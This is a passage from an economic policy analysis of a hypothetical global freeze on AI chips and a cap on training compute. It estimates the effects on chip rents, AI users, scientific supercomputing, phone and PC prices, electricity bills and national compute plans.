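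In November, contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips fell by 10 percent, for most contracts the first monthly fall on record. SemiAnalysis attributed this to new supply, including about 300 megawatts of computing that foreign customers had to give up under new US rules, rather than to weaker demand. *SpaceX傳大砍輝達Blackwell GPU租金 最高降35％、Anthropic不再續租5萬顆H200* (2026), from Taiwan's 自由時報, adds that SpaceX had reportedly cut rents on small clusters by up to about 35 percent and that Anthropic was reportedly letting a lease on 50,000 H200s lapse. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Elon Musk, who both rents out chips and rents them from others, replied that rents for large clusters with fast connections were still rising sharply and that only clusters of under 5,000 chips had become cheaper.

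If SemiAnalysis is right, rents fell because supply rose, which supports the mechanism. If demand was weakening instead, the assumed 2.5-fold growth is too high and the freeze would cost less than the table implies. One month of data is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

DeepSeek's users faced a different kind of rationing that month. On November 15 they began to report new restrictions on the company's free app and website, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek users report chat limits as the service cites capacity constraints* (2026). Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026) lists them: daily quotas that some people used up in under two hours, a limit of about 40,000 characters on a single input, and a block on continuing long conversations after a week or less without activity. DeepSeek published no announcement or policy,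 and its only explanation was in notices to users, which gave insufficient computing power as the reason. Use of its models had grown very quickly. 第一财经's *调用量冲上全球第一，DeepSeek开始对免费用户“限额”了* (2026) reports that the weekly volume of one of them on OpenRouter rose from 15.8 trillion tokens in mid-September to 59.2 trillion in mid-November.

The quotas did not apply to software developers, who pay for each token. Some of the people who ran into them said they would gladly pay too, but DeepSeek sells no subscription. When companies ration by quota, the true loss exceeds the integral in the deadweight-loss formula, because the formula assumes that the least valuable uses drop out. A price roughly ensures this, but a quota cuts off a student halfway through revising a thesis at the same point as someone chatting idly, however much each of them values continuing. Nobody collects a scarcity rent to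 offset the loss, either.

### What users and firms get from AI services

The formula also depends on how much users value what they lose, and revenue is only a lower bound on that. With a constant elasticity e above 1, the value users receive beyond what they pay equals their spending divided by (e − 1), so at e = 1.5 it is twice their spending. The result is infinite at an elasticity of 1, which mainly shows that elasticities measured near today's prices are a poor guide to the value of the most important uses.

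The economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that American adults got about $97 billion of benefit from generative AI in 2024 beyond what they paid. They had asked people how much money they would want to give it up for a month. The main providers' US revenue from generative AI that year was about $7 billion. The survey answers are shaky because nobody actually had to give anything up, and usage has grown enormously since 2024. Still, most of the benefit went to people who paid nothing, and DeepSeek restricted those users first.

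For firms the evidence is thinner. The International Center for Law & Economics' research review, *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, cites work by Diane Coyle and John Lourenze Poquiz, who argue that national accounts miss gains in the form of saved time or better quality. It also cites the "productivity J-curve" of Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, in which firms that adopt a new general-purpose technology first spend heavily on reorganising and training, so measured productivity can stagnate or fall before it rises. If that holds for AI, the amount a firm is willing to pay for computing in 2027 understates the computing's later value to it, and a freeze would price out some experiments whose benefits no one can yet foresee.

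Willingness to pay is also an imperfect guide to what matters. Demirer and colleagues found that customers paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for search engine optimisation (getting web pages ranked higher) and $0.17 for translation. Translation can run on small, cheap models that need little computing, so it would probably survive a freeze. But when the two uses compete for the same chip in a market, the higher bidder gets it.

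### Who keeps the scarcity rent

A government that fixes the chip stock also decides, on purpose or by default, who receives the scarcity rent. At an elasticity of 1, the rent is 60 percent of the spending that would have occurred without the freeze, so this choice involves about as much money as the freeze itself.

The example chip freeze lets existing owners keep their chips. Five American hyperscalers would then nominally receive 71 percent of the rent, or about $240 billion a year if the elasticity is 1.5. Some of it would go to their tenants instead. A developer with a five-year lease at a fixed price keeps paying that price while the market rate climbs, and it can sublet what it does not need. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* describes AI companies already offering spare capacity. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing, so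 a freeze could give them a windfall until their leases end and much higher prices afterwards.

The right to replace a worn-out chip would also become valuable. If that right belongs to the chip's owner, the owner keeps the rent. If governments instead license chip makers to produce a fixed number of replacements, as Al Ramiah and colleagues propose for chip production generally, Nvidia and its competitors could charge nearly the full scarcity value for each new chip and so would collect much of the rent.

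Governments could require a permit for every H100-equivalent in operation and auction the permits each year. Users would pay the same rental prices as before, because the number of chips and the demand for them would be the same, but the scarcity rent would go to the treasury, which could return it to users. Existing owners would oppose this because they would have to buy permits for hardware they had already paid for.

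Regulators can auction tradable permits or give them away. Bornstein and Bedi describe the usual ways of giving them away in their proposal for AI, which borrows from carbon markets. Under grandfathering, each company receives permits for a fraction of its past use. If the fraction is 0.95, a company that used a million H100-equivalents gets permits for 950,000. This rewards the companies that used the most. Under benchmarking, a company receives permits in proportion to its current output, multiplied by a standard for how much computing that output should take, so efficient producers have permits left over to sell. Benchmarking suits carbon better than chips because it places no ceiling on output. The number of permits grows as companies serve more customers, so a regulator that wants a fixed stock would have to scale all allocations down each year. The carbon markets that Bornstein and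 Bedi survey, in the European Union, China, California and South Korea, give out free allowances mainly to keep companies from moving somewhere with looser rules, a reason that a worldwide freeze would remove.

The market already has most of what permit trading would need. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes futures contracts that CME Group, a Chicago exchange operator, and the data firm Silicon Data announced in May 2026. The contracts settle against indexes of chip rents, and preset rates convert other chips into a standard unit, one H100 running for one hour with 16-bit numbers. Regulators had not yet approved the contracts. On the day a government announces a freeze, an analyst could use the prices of such futures to see how traders expect it to affect rents.

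Japan's limits on car exports to the United States were an earlier quota of this kind. Japan introduced them in 1981 under pressure from Washington, at first allowing 1.68 million cars a year. Its trade ministry divided the total among the carmakers largely by their past exports, so the rent went to Japanese companies. Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes estimated in 1999 that the limits cost American car buyers about $13 billion and raised American carmakers' profits by about $10 billion. A tariff with similar effects would have brought the US Treasury roughly $11 billion.

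The quota limited the number of cars, not their value, so Japanese carmakers exported better ones. Robert Feenstra found in 1984 that about two thirds of the initial rise in import prices reflected higher quality rather than a higher price for the same car. A freeze that counts H100-equivalents would encourage the same response, since every owner replacing a chip would choose the one with the fastest memory for its H100-equivalent rating.

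## What a chip limit does to scientific supercomputing

The H100-equivalent suits scientific machines even less well than commercial ones. Simulations of the climate or a fusion reactor mostly use 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors pile up over millions of steps, while AI needs only 16 or 8 bits. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines an H100-equivalent by 8-bit speed alone. Yet many publicly funded supercomputers, which scientists usually use for free once a committee approves their projects, now contain the same kinds of chip as commercial AI data centres. A limit on AI chips therefore covers them unless its drafters write an exemption.

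### Four machines against the thresholds

El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, mainly simulates nuclear weapons. JUPITER, in Germany, is Europe's fastest supercomputer, and Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is Britain's largest public AI machine. Lux, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, is the US Department of Energy's newest machine.

*Power & grid demand*, a table of large data centres, lists El Capitan at 44,143 H100-equivalents. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 23,536 Nvidia GH200 chips in JUPITER and 5,448 in Isambard-AI. Each GH200 contains one processor of the same generation and speed as the H100, so it counts as one H100-equivalent. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility (OLCF) gives Lux a combined 8-bit speed of 2×10^19 FLOP/s. An H100 reaches about 2×10^15 FLOP/s at 8-bit, so Lux equals about 10,000 H100s. The times below assume that each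 H100-equivalent does 10^15 FLOP/s of useful work and that the whole machine runs one job.

| Machine | H100-equivalents | Share of the 31 million in the example chip freeze | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 44,143 | 0.14% | 6 hours | 2.6 days |
| JUPITER | 23,536 | 0.08% | 12 hours | 5 days |
| Lux | about 10,000 | 0.03% | 28 hours | 12 days |
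| Isambard-AI | 5,448 | 0.02% | 2 days | 3 weeks |

Scher and colleagues would require a monitored site for any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, and even Isambard-AI is 340 times that size. The rule would be a modest burden for most national centres, since their machines are already in well-known buildings. It would be harder to apply to El Capitan, because the United States is very unlikely to let Chinese inspectors see what a weapons laboratory computes.

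A cap on machine speed could affect scientific supercomputing more than a limit on the chip stock. The plan by Miotti and colleagues would ban machines above 10^19 FLOP/s. If the ban covers machines that never train AI models, it would rule out El Capitan, which is about four times over that speed, and JUPITER, which is about twice over it. Lux is right at the limit.

### How much of the stock science uses

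The TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers by 64-bit speed, gives a way to estimate the total. According to 翁 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*, the 500 machines together reached 19.57×10^18 FLOP/s in November 2026. El Capitan delivers about 41×10^12 of 64-bit speed per H100-equivalent and Lux about 22×10^12. If the whole list resembled one or the other:

- like El Capitan: 19.57×10^18 ÷ 41×10^12 ≈ 480,000 H100-equivalents
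- like Lux: 19.57×10^18 ÷ 22×10^12 ≈ 890,000 H100-equivalents

That is 1.5 to 3 percent of the 31 million in the freeze, so about 2 percent is a reasonable estimate. The estimate includes some company machines, such as Microsoft's Eagle, and some machines with no AI chips. It leaves out university clusters that never entered the list and research on rented chips.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* finds that governments and universities own just under 20 percent of the computing power of the large AI supercomputers in one database. That share is probably inflated, because public owners announce their machines more readily than companies do. Twenty percent of the whole chip stock would be about 6 million H100-equivalents, or 140 machines the size of El Capitan, and governments and universities own nothing close to that.

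### What the freeze would take from science

Public centres own their chips, so the rise in rents doesn't affect them directly. They lose growth in computing capacity instead, and estimates of that growth vary widely. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of public AI clusters has grown 1.8-fold a year, against 2.7-fold for private ones. At the public rate, a one-year freeze would leave science with 56 percent of the capacity it would otherwise have had. But the total speed of the TOP500 rose only 4.4 percent in the six months to November 2026, and at that rate the figure would be 92 percent.

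The slower figure may be a result of the AI boom. Only 27 machines on the November list were new, the smallest number since the list began in 1993, and 翁 reports that its organisers think growth has moved to large AI clusters. Six months is a short period, though, and centres replace their machines only about every five years. If commercial buyers are already outbidding scientists for hardware, a freeze would make that worse.

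The same loss of computing affects some kinds of work more than others. In a weather or climate model, halving the distance between grid points takes eight times the computation, because there are four times as many points and the time step is halved. A centre with 56 percent of the computing it had planned can therefore run the same simulation by widening the grid by the cube root of 1.8, or about 22 percent, for example from one kilometre to 1.2. A materials scientist who screens thousands of candidate compounds in separate jobs can't offset the loss this way, and screens 44 percent fewer.

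The Lux supercomputer illustrates the cost of delay. ORNL, the laboratory that houses it, says its planned work includes fusion, fission, materials, manufacturing and the power grid. In October 2025 the U.S. Department of Energy (2025) promised the machine for early 2026, but StorageReview gave October 2026 as the start of funded projects. Lux supplies 3.5 million node-hours a year, with eight chips per node, so each six months of delay loses 1.75 million node-hours. At $1.50 per H100-equivalent-hour, that is about $52 million of computing. This is a lower bound because it excludes any value of the research beyond the price of the machine time.

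Evidence of unmet demand is only suggestive. A UK government evidence paper projects that the public sector could need 0.2 gigawatts of computing by 2030, twenty times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and a second machine, Dawn. This figure is a forecast, and it covers healthcare services as well as research. In the United States, TechNews' *美國能源部 Genesis Mission 首批獲選 278 項計畫出爐，AI 加速能源與國安科研突破* (2026) reports that the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to speed up science with AI, received a record response to its first funding call and chose 278 projects. But applicants were asking for money, and not all of them need a supercomputer.

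The loss could continue even after a centre replaces its machine, because newer AI chips devote less of their capacity to 64-bit arithmetic. Under the freeze, Livermore could replace El Capitan with up to 44,143 H100-equivalents of chips like those in Lux, but its measured 64-bit speed would fall from 1.8×10^18 FLOP/s to about 10^18, a loss of nearly half its simulation capacity. Drafters could avoid this by letting scientific centres count their chips by 64-bit speed, though that would give them extra AI capacity with every replacement.

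Scientists also buy AI from companies. *SC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026), a report on the main supercomputing conference by an employee of a storage vendor, describes users who began running the coding agents Claude Code and Codex on scientific machines before most centres were ready for them. The models behind those agents run on commercial chips, so under a chip limit these researchers would pay the same scarcity prices as everyone else.

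### Scientific models under a training cap

The example training cap of 10^25 FLOP would have stopped none of the best-known scientific models. ESM3, a protein model that the start-up EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, has 98 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and took 1.07×10^24 FLOP to train. Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, came out in early 2025. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each unit of data, and Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters and read 9.3 trillion DNA letters:

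- 6 × 40×10^9 × 9.3×10^12 ≈ 2.2×10^24 FLOP

Weather models are far smaller. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, which produces a ten-day global forecast in under a minute, on 32 of its own chips for about four weeks. Even if the chips had run at their full rated speed the whole time, the training would have used about 2×10^22 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the cap.

ESM3 exceeds the 10^24 limit of Scher and colleagues by 7 percent and Evo 2 is at more than double the limit, while GraphCast remains legal. How much a cap restricts science therefore depends almost entirely on which of these two thresholds it uses, and for now the field it affects is biology.

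Training compute for biology models could grow about 4.5-fold from Evo 2's level before reaching the 10^25 cap. If the largest biology models grow only as fast as public clusters, 1.8-fold a year, one will reach the cap in the second half of 2027. Frontier language models have grown four- to fivefold a year, and a biology model that kept up with them would have reached it in early 2026.

Regulators are also least likely to be lenient in biology. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP for general models but at 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, because such models might help somebody design a pathogen. Scher and colleagues encourage exemptions for safe, application-specific AI, such as self-driving cars. A protein model is clearly application-specific, but it may not be safe.

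Their plan also covers scientific models well below its ban. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval, and one percent of Isambard-AI can perform that much computation in about two days. Inspectors would then check that the run used only approved methods and no new algorithms. A biologist applying a standard method to new data could work under this rule, but it would forbid a university group's research on new algorithms, however small the model.

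### Ways to exempt science

A reserved quota is the simplest exemption from a chip freeze. If it matched what public machines already hold, it would take no chips from other users at first. But if it grew 1.8-fold a year, as public clusters have, a quota that started at 2 percent of the frozen stock would take up a fifth of it after four years.

The larger problem is that scientific machines could be diverted to commercial work. At an elasticity of 1, one year of the freeze raises the hourly rent per H100-equivalent from an assumed $1.50 to $3.75. Renting out all of JUPITER's 23,536 H100-equivalents would then bring in about $770 million a year, more than the roughly €500 million that Europe budgeted for the machine and six years of operation. That would give a finance ministry a reason to rent it out. Some public machines already sell time. OLCF reserves half of Lux's hours for paying customers,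 including AMD, which supplied the chips and shared the cost. The smallest package is 175,000 node-hours, enough for a training run of between 3×10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, depending on how efficiently the buyer uses the chips. A company could therefore train a general language model larger than Evo 2 on a machine that counts as scientific.

Approving projects one by one guards against this but takes time. The US government wanted the Genesis Mission to move quickly, yet it launched the programme in November 2025, chose the first projects in July 2026 and expected them on Lux in October, eleven months after the launch. Approval also requires a way to check that projects do what their applications describe. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider having inspectors re-run part of the declared work, which El Capitan's owner would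 refuse. They find limits on the connections between groups of chips more promising, because training needs fast links and answering text queries doesn't. But simulation also needs fast links. If JUPITER were divided into 184 groups of 128 chips with limited connections between them, it could still serve a chatbot but could hardly run a global climate model, in which neighbouring regions exchange data at every time step.

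Exempting some types of chip would spare everyone the paperwork, but the same chip often does both scientific and AI work, as in Lux, and chips without a dedicated AI accelerator are no longer clearly harmless. The world's fastest supercomputer, LineShine in Shenzhen, contains only general-purpose processors, which China built because US export rules denied it American accelerators. Those processors have built-in support for the matrix arithmetic that AI relies on, along with high-bandwidth memory (Cozma 2026, *TOP500 at ISC’26*). At its benchmark speed, using slow 64-bit arithmetic, LineShine would perform 10^25 operations in 53 days. Real training would run less efficiently, but it would also use shorter numbers, which are faster to process. An exemption for such processors would give chip makers a reason to put as much AI capacity into them as the definition allowed, just as Nvidia designed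 the H20 around export limits.

Every version of the exemption needs a definition of "research". Frontier developers, whose own R&D uses several times as much compute as public science, would gain the most from a broad one. Limiting the exemption to machines that governments and universities own would keep those companies out. It would also have excluded both large biology models, since a start-up built ESM3 and the Arc Institute trained Evo 2 on Nvidia's commercial cloud.

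## What a chip limit costs and saves households

A chip limit would make gaming cards or consoles harder for households to buy if its definition of "AI chip" covers them. But it could make phones and computers cheaper by freeing the factories that now supply AI data centres. It would also affect electricity bills by slowing the growth of those data centres.

### Which devices count as AI chips

The table compares devices by 8-bit speed, the measure Epoch AI uses for its H100-equivalents. US export rules instead use "total processing performance" (TPP), which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by how many bits each number has. At 8 bits, TPP is eight times the speed.

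| Device | Trillion 8-bit operations per second | H100-equivalents | TPP | Memory bandwidth, gigabytes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 1 | 15,832 | 3,350 |
| RTX 5090, gaming card (2025) | 838 | 0.42 | 6,704 | 1,792 |
| RTX 4090, gaming card (2022) | 661 | 0.33 | 5,285 | 1,008 |
| PlayStation 5 Pro, console | 300 | 0.15 | 2,400 | 576 |
| Laptop that just meets Microsoft's Copilot+ standard | 40 | 0.02 | 320 | about 120 |
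| iPhone 16 Pro | 35 | 0.02 | 280 | about 60 |

No household comes near the limit of 16 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues set for unmonitored clusters, since reaching it would take 38 RTX 5090s. A rule that applies to individual chips is more likely to affect households. Such a rule can be based on a chip's speed, its memory bandwidth (how fast it reads its memory) or whether its maker sells it for data centres. US export rules have used all three.

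### The gaming card that export rules caught

In October 2023 the United States tightened its controls on AI chips bound for China. According to Mondaq, the strictest category covered any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, as well as chips with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. The hardware journalist Jarred Walton explains that this second test stops buyers from building a supercomputer out of many slower chips.

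The density test alone would have caught ordinary gaming cards. Nvidia's RTX 4070, a $600 card, has a TPP of about 1,860 and an area of 294 square millimetres, which gives a density of 6.3. The rule therefore excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 that are not designed or marketed for data centres. Export Compliance Daily reports that officials saw no security risk in chips for gaming, phones, electric vehicles and laptops.

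The RTX 4090, then Nvidia's fastest gaming card, was about 10 percent over that ceiling, and the restriction on it took effect on November 17, 2023. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) describes an exception that could still allow sales of consumer chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more without a licence. The exporter notifies the government, which decides within 25 days whether the sale may proceed or needs a licence, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which wrote the rule. Nvidia also designed a slower card for China, the RTX 4090D, with 11 percent fewer cores and a TPP of about 4,700.

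The ceiling had some justification, because workshops in China were stripping RTX 4090s and rebuilding them as cards for AI servers. In April 2025 the United States added a limit based on memory bandwidth, aimed at the H20. Nvidia later sold a version of the RTX 5090 in China with a quarter less bandwidth than the original. Two different limits, both meant for data-centre chips, therefore changed a gaming product.

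A freeze that copied the 2023 rule would cover the RTX 5090 but not consoles, laptops or phones. Dropping the speed ceiling would spare gamers too, but it would weaken enforcement somewhat. Nvidia counted more than 100 million PCs with its RTX cards in 2024. If the typical card is as fast as an RTX 3060, about a twentieth of an H100, they add up to 5 million H100-equivalents, or a sixth of the frozen stock. Most of these cards are scattered across homes and offices, but a freeze would make computing power scarcer and so make gathering them more profitable. Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer graphics cards from their analysis and leave open whether such cards could be used to break an agreement. The example chip freeze covers only chips designed or sold for data centres, so it would affect households only indirectly.

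### The memory shortage of 2025 and 2026

Phones, computers and AI servers all need DRAM, the fast working memory, and NAND flash, which keeps data when the power is off. AI chips use a stacked form of DRAM called high-bandwidth memory, which only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make. Micron estimates that it takes about three times as much factory capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM. These manufacturers therefore have less capacity for everyone else when AI companies buy more of it.

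DRAM and NAND costs had risen more than 300 percent in a year by August 2026, according to Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026) of the market research firm IDC, in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*. IDC's December forecast appears in Gangwar (2026), *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*, and in TechSpot's *PC shipments are headed for their lowest level since 2005* (2026). The table combines these figures. The average prices for 2025 and 2026 and the 2025 PC total are calculated from IDC's growth rates.

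| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| of which under $200 | 533 million | 285 million | 180 million |
| Average phone price | $455 | $585 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

PC prices have also risen steeply. In the fourth quarter of 2026 the average PC cost 34.8 percent more than a year earlier, and the average Windows laptop in North America 60.5 percent more, according to *Bis zu 30% teurere Smartphones und Laptops* (Brecher 2026). *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (Hively 2026) attributes soaring graphics card prices to the same DRAM shortage. For consoles there is only an early forecast from the research firm TrendForce, which in late 2025 expected shipments to fall by 4.4 percent in 2026, rather than the 3.5 percent it had expected before. Most of the rise in memory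 prices came after that forecast.

The rise in the average phone price overstates how much a given phone's price rises, because the cheapest phones are disappearing. Phones under $200 made up 42 percent of sales in 2025 and will make up 19 percent in 2027 on IDC's forecast. If those phones cost $130 on average in 2025, the rest cost about $690. Keeping both prices fixed and changing only the mix raises the average from $455 to $584, and this $129 is more than half of the $227 increase. The remaining $98 is closer to a like-for-like rise but is probably too low, since a $180 phone that now costs $230 counts here as a change in mix. The like-for-like rise is somewhere between $98 and $227.

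People who can afford only the cheapest phones lose the most. Popal and colleagues count 173 million phones sold for under $100 in 2025, and sales in that segment were down almost 60 percent in the second quarter of 2026. They expect shipments to emerging markets to fall by more than 20 percent this year.

AI's contribution to this is less clear. IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements take up about half of available DRAM and NAND capacity. *AI Could Wipe Out Budget Smartphones In 2027* (Sohail, 2026) reports an estimate of more than 60 percent for DRAM in 2027. Before the shortage became severe, IDC expected phone sales to grow by 1.2 percent in 2026, according to TelecomLead's *Global smartphone shipments to decline 0.9% in 2026* (2025). The world will buy about 190 million fewer phones this year than that forecast implied.

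Attributing the whole gap to AI gives an upper bound. In May, IDC (2026) called memory the main cause of the decline but "no longer working alone". PC shipments fell 20.1 percent in the third quarter, but IDC's *PC Market Woes Continue* (2026) attributes part of that drop to sellers having stocked up before prices rose.

### How much memory a freeze would release

Under the example chip freeze, few AI chips would need replacing before 2029, so orders for the memory used with new AI chips would fall to a small fraction of their present level. If AI demand for memory fell by four fifths, memory makers would need other buyers for about 40 percent of the world's production capacity.

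Freeing capacity in some other parts of the AI supply chain would help households less. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all advanced processors, uses a special packaging process for AI chips that phones do not need. Its most advanced production lines also make phone processors, but memory is the component in short supply.

Lower memory prices would take about a year to reach the shops. Factories would first have to convert lines from high-bandwidth to ordinary memory, and a DRAM wafer then takes three to four months to process. Device makers also buy parts one or two quarters ahead. Long-term contracts would add to the delay. Chen (2026) reports in *Samsung* that Samsung is moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into binding multi-year agreements. AI companies that hold such agreements would have to resell the memory or pay to cancel.

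A freeze that began in mid-2026 would therefore bring relief in the second half of 2027. How much that is worth to households depends on when relief would have come anyway, and forecasters disagree:

- Chiang (2026), in *Sigmaintell*, reports a Beijing consultancy's view that the gap between supply and demand will narrow significantly in 2027.
- すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) gives TrendForce's forecast that DRAM contract prices will fall from early 2028.
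- IDC expects relief only in the second half of 2028.

If IDC is right, the freeze brings relief forward by about a year. If the Beijing consultancy is right, households gain next to nothing.

Households also gain little if memory makers respond by producing less. Micron, SK Hynix and Samsung cut production in 2022 and 2023, when prices collapsed after the pandemic, and prices recovered by the end of 2023. These three companies control most of the market, so each can see that extra output mainly lowers its own prices. *Tech Exec Says China Is About to Burst the Memory Chip Pricing* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Acer's chairman already accuses the big suppliers of using public shortage forecasts as a covert pricing signal, though Acer buys memory and has an interest in saying so. A freeze could also lead memory makers to cancel the new factories planned for 2028, which would leave less capacity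 to supply households later.

The best evidence that prices would fall anyway comes from Jim Handy, a memory analyst, who told Lee (2026) that they could return to 2024 levels if the hyperscalers cut their AI spending (*AI spending binge puts Samsung, SK at risk of memory price collapse*). IDC is more doubtful. Hunt (2026), in *Think PC prices are bad now?*, reports that IDC expects PC sales not to rebound even if AI cools off. Tom's Hardware's *IDC slashes 2026 PC shipment forecast amid memory shortages* quotes an IDC analyst as saying that prices are unlikely to return to 2025 levels.

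Handy's scenario is closer to a freeze, because a worldwide ban on extra AI chips would cut demand much faster than a slowdown in spending. But three sellers with a record of cutting output would probably keep part of the gain. If half of the 2027 price increase went away, the average phone would cost $50 to $115 less. Across 953 million phones, that is $48 billion to $109 billion for the year. Most of the savings would come out of memory makers' profits, so they are largely a transfer to households. The gain for society comes from the phones that people could afford again.

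### Electricity bills

A large new data centre can lower household electricity bills by helping to pay for power lines, which cost about the same however much electricity flows through them. But when power stations are scarce, it drives up the price of electricity for everyone.

Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found in 2025 that US states with faster growth in electricity demand between 2019 and 2024 tended to see lower prices. Demand growth of 10 percent was associated with a price about 0.6 cents per kilowatt-hour lower. A typical US household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year, so it would have saved about $63 annually. The result is a correlation, and many states had spare electricity capacity in those years.

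In the PJM region, which covers all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, power has run short. PJM pays power stations in advance to be available, at prices set by auction. Its independent market monitor attributed $23.1 billion of the cost of three auctions, for the years from mid-2025 to mid-2028, to data centres:

- $23.1 billion ÷ 3 years = $7.7 billion a year
- households' share, at two fifths of electricity use: $3.1 billion
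- $3.1 billion ÷ 27 million households ≈ $115 a year, or just under $10 a month

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and North Carolina State universities estimated in 2025 that data centres and cryptocurrency mining would raise the cost of generating US electricity 8 percent by 2030, and more than 25 percent in northern Virginia. Virginia's legislative auditors concluded in 2024 that data centres were paying their full share of costs, but warned that further growth could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's electricity bill by 2040.

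A freeze leaves existing data centres running and prevents only new demand. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10,000 H100-equivalents with about 10 megawatts, or one kilowatt each. Newer chips need less power per H100-equivalent, so the 47 million that a freeze would prevent in its first year would have drawn roughly 35 gigawatts. If 72 percent of that demand were in the United States, as in recent years, it would be about 5 percent of US electricity use. Wiser's correlation then implies that the freeze would cost a household about $3 a month in forgone savings. In PJM, the freeze could instead save a household less than $10 a month, because the $10 estimate includes data centres that already exist.

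Savings in PJM would also arrive late, because auctions have already set most prices until May 2028. Utilities that have built lines for data centres that never open may pass the cost on to their other customers. Some utilities have guarded against this. AEP Ohio, for example, requires new data centres to pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, whether they use it or not. The effect is probably close to zero in most countries outside the United States, with exceptions such as Ireland, where data centres use more than a fifth of the electricity.

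### The sign and size of each effect

A training cap would not restrict household devices. An RTX 5090 running at its full rated speed would need more than 700 years to reach 10^25 FLOP. The cap would affect memory and electricity only if it led AI companies to invest less. If it cut their memory orders by a tenth, it would free about 5 percent of the world's memory capacity, an eighth of what the freeze might free. If developers instead used their chips for smaller training runs or to serve customers, it would free no capacity.

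The figures below leave out dearer AI services, which households also pay for under a freeze.

| Effect on households | Example chip freeze | Example training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Access to devices | None; buyers of the fastest gaming cards lose if the limit also has a speed ceiling | None |
| Phone prices | Saving of $50 to $115 per phone for about a year; close to zero if the shortage ends in 2027 or memory makers cut output | Small saving, if investment falls |
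| US electricity bills | Between $3 a month more and $10 a month less, with PJM savings mostly after mid-2028 | Close to zero |

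## What a chip limit does to national compute plans

Governments want AI chips in their own countries to train models in national languages, attract industry and depend less on American cloud companies. Most of their plans rely on chips that had not been made by mid-2026, so the example chip freeze would stop those plans partway.

### What governments have planned

If the world had 31 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026 and Epoch AI's country shares still held, about 22 million were in the United States, 3 million in China, and under 6 million in all other countries combined.

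The table lists plans announced between 2024 and February 2026, and governments may have changed some of them since. It treats the chips in the newer plans as Nvidia B200s. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, equates 50,000 H100s with about 22,000 B200s, so the table counts each B200 as 2.3 H100-equivalents. It counts each of India's older, mixed chips as one H100-equivalent, which probably overstates their performance.

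| Place | Plan | Money | H100-equivalents | Share of the frozen stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Four or five "AI gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each | €20 billion fund, to be joined by private investors | Up to 1.15 million | 3.7% |
| United Arab Emirates | Up to 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, reported in May 2025 | No public total | 1.15 million a year | 3.7% |
| South Korea | 260,000 Nvidia chips by 2030, of which 50,000 for the government | 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion) for the first 13,000 public chips | 600,000 | 1.9% |
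| United Kingdom | 120,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026, mostly private | Up to £11 billion, mostly private | 280,000 | 0.9% |
| India | 38,000 subsidised chips, with 20,000 more announced in February 2026 | 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) for the whole IndiaAI Mission | Up to 58,000 | 0.2% |
| Japan | No national chip target | More than ¥10 trillion (about $65 billion) by 2030, much of it for chip factories | – | – |

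Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, Humain, has also announced several hundred thousand Nvidia chips over five years.

The national plans that give figures, counting one year of the Emirati deal, add up to a little over 3 million H100-equivalents. That is 7 percent of what the freeze would keep from being added in its first year. Exempting them all would raise the frozen stock by a tenth at most, and by less if some of the chips arrived before mid-2026. But the exempted total would grow, because the Emirati deal renews every year and governments without a plan would quickly write one to get an exemption.

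The freeze caps the world's total chip stock but not any one country's. South Korea could still buy or rent chips from existing owners at the scarcity price. Assuming an elasticity of 1, a fixed budget would rent 40 percent as much computing a year into the freeze as it would have without the freeze.

### The American ceiling of January 2025

The closest any government has come to setting national ceilings was a US export rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The Biden administration published it in its last week. It covered advanced AI chips made anywhere with American technology, which meant practically all of them outside China, and it divided the world into three tiers:

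- The top tier was the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and ten members of the European Union. Their companies could buy freely after certifying that they met certain conditions.
- The bottom tier was China, Russia and other countries under a US arms embargo. Existing bans on them continued.
- The middle tier was everyone else, from India, Poland and Switzerland to Yemen.

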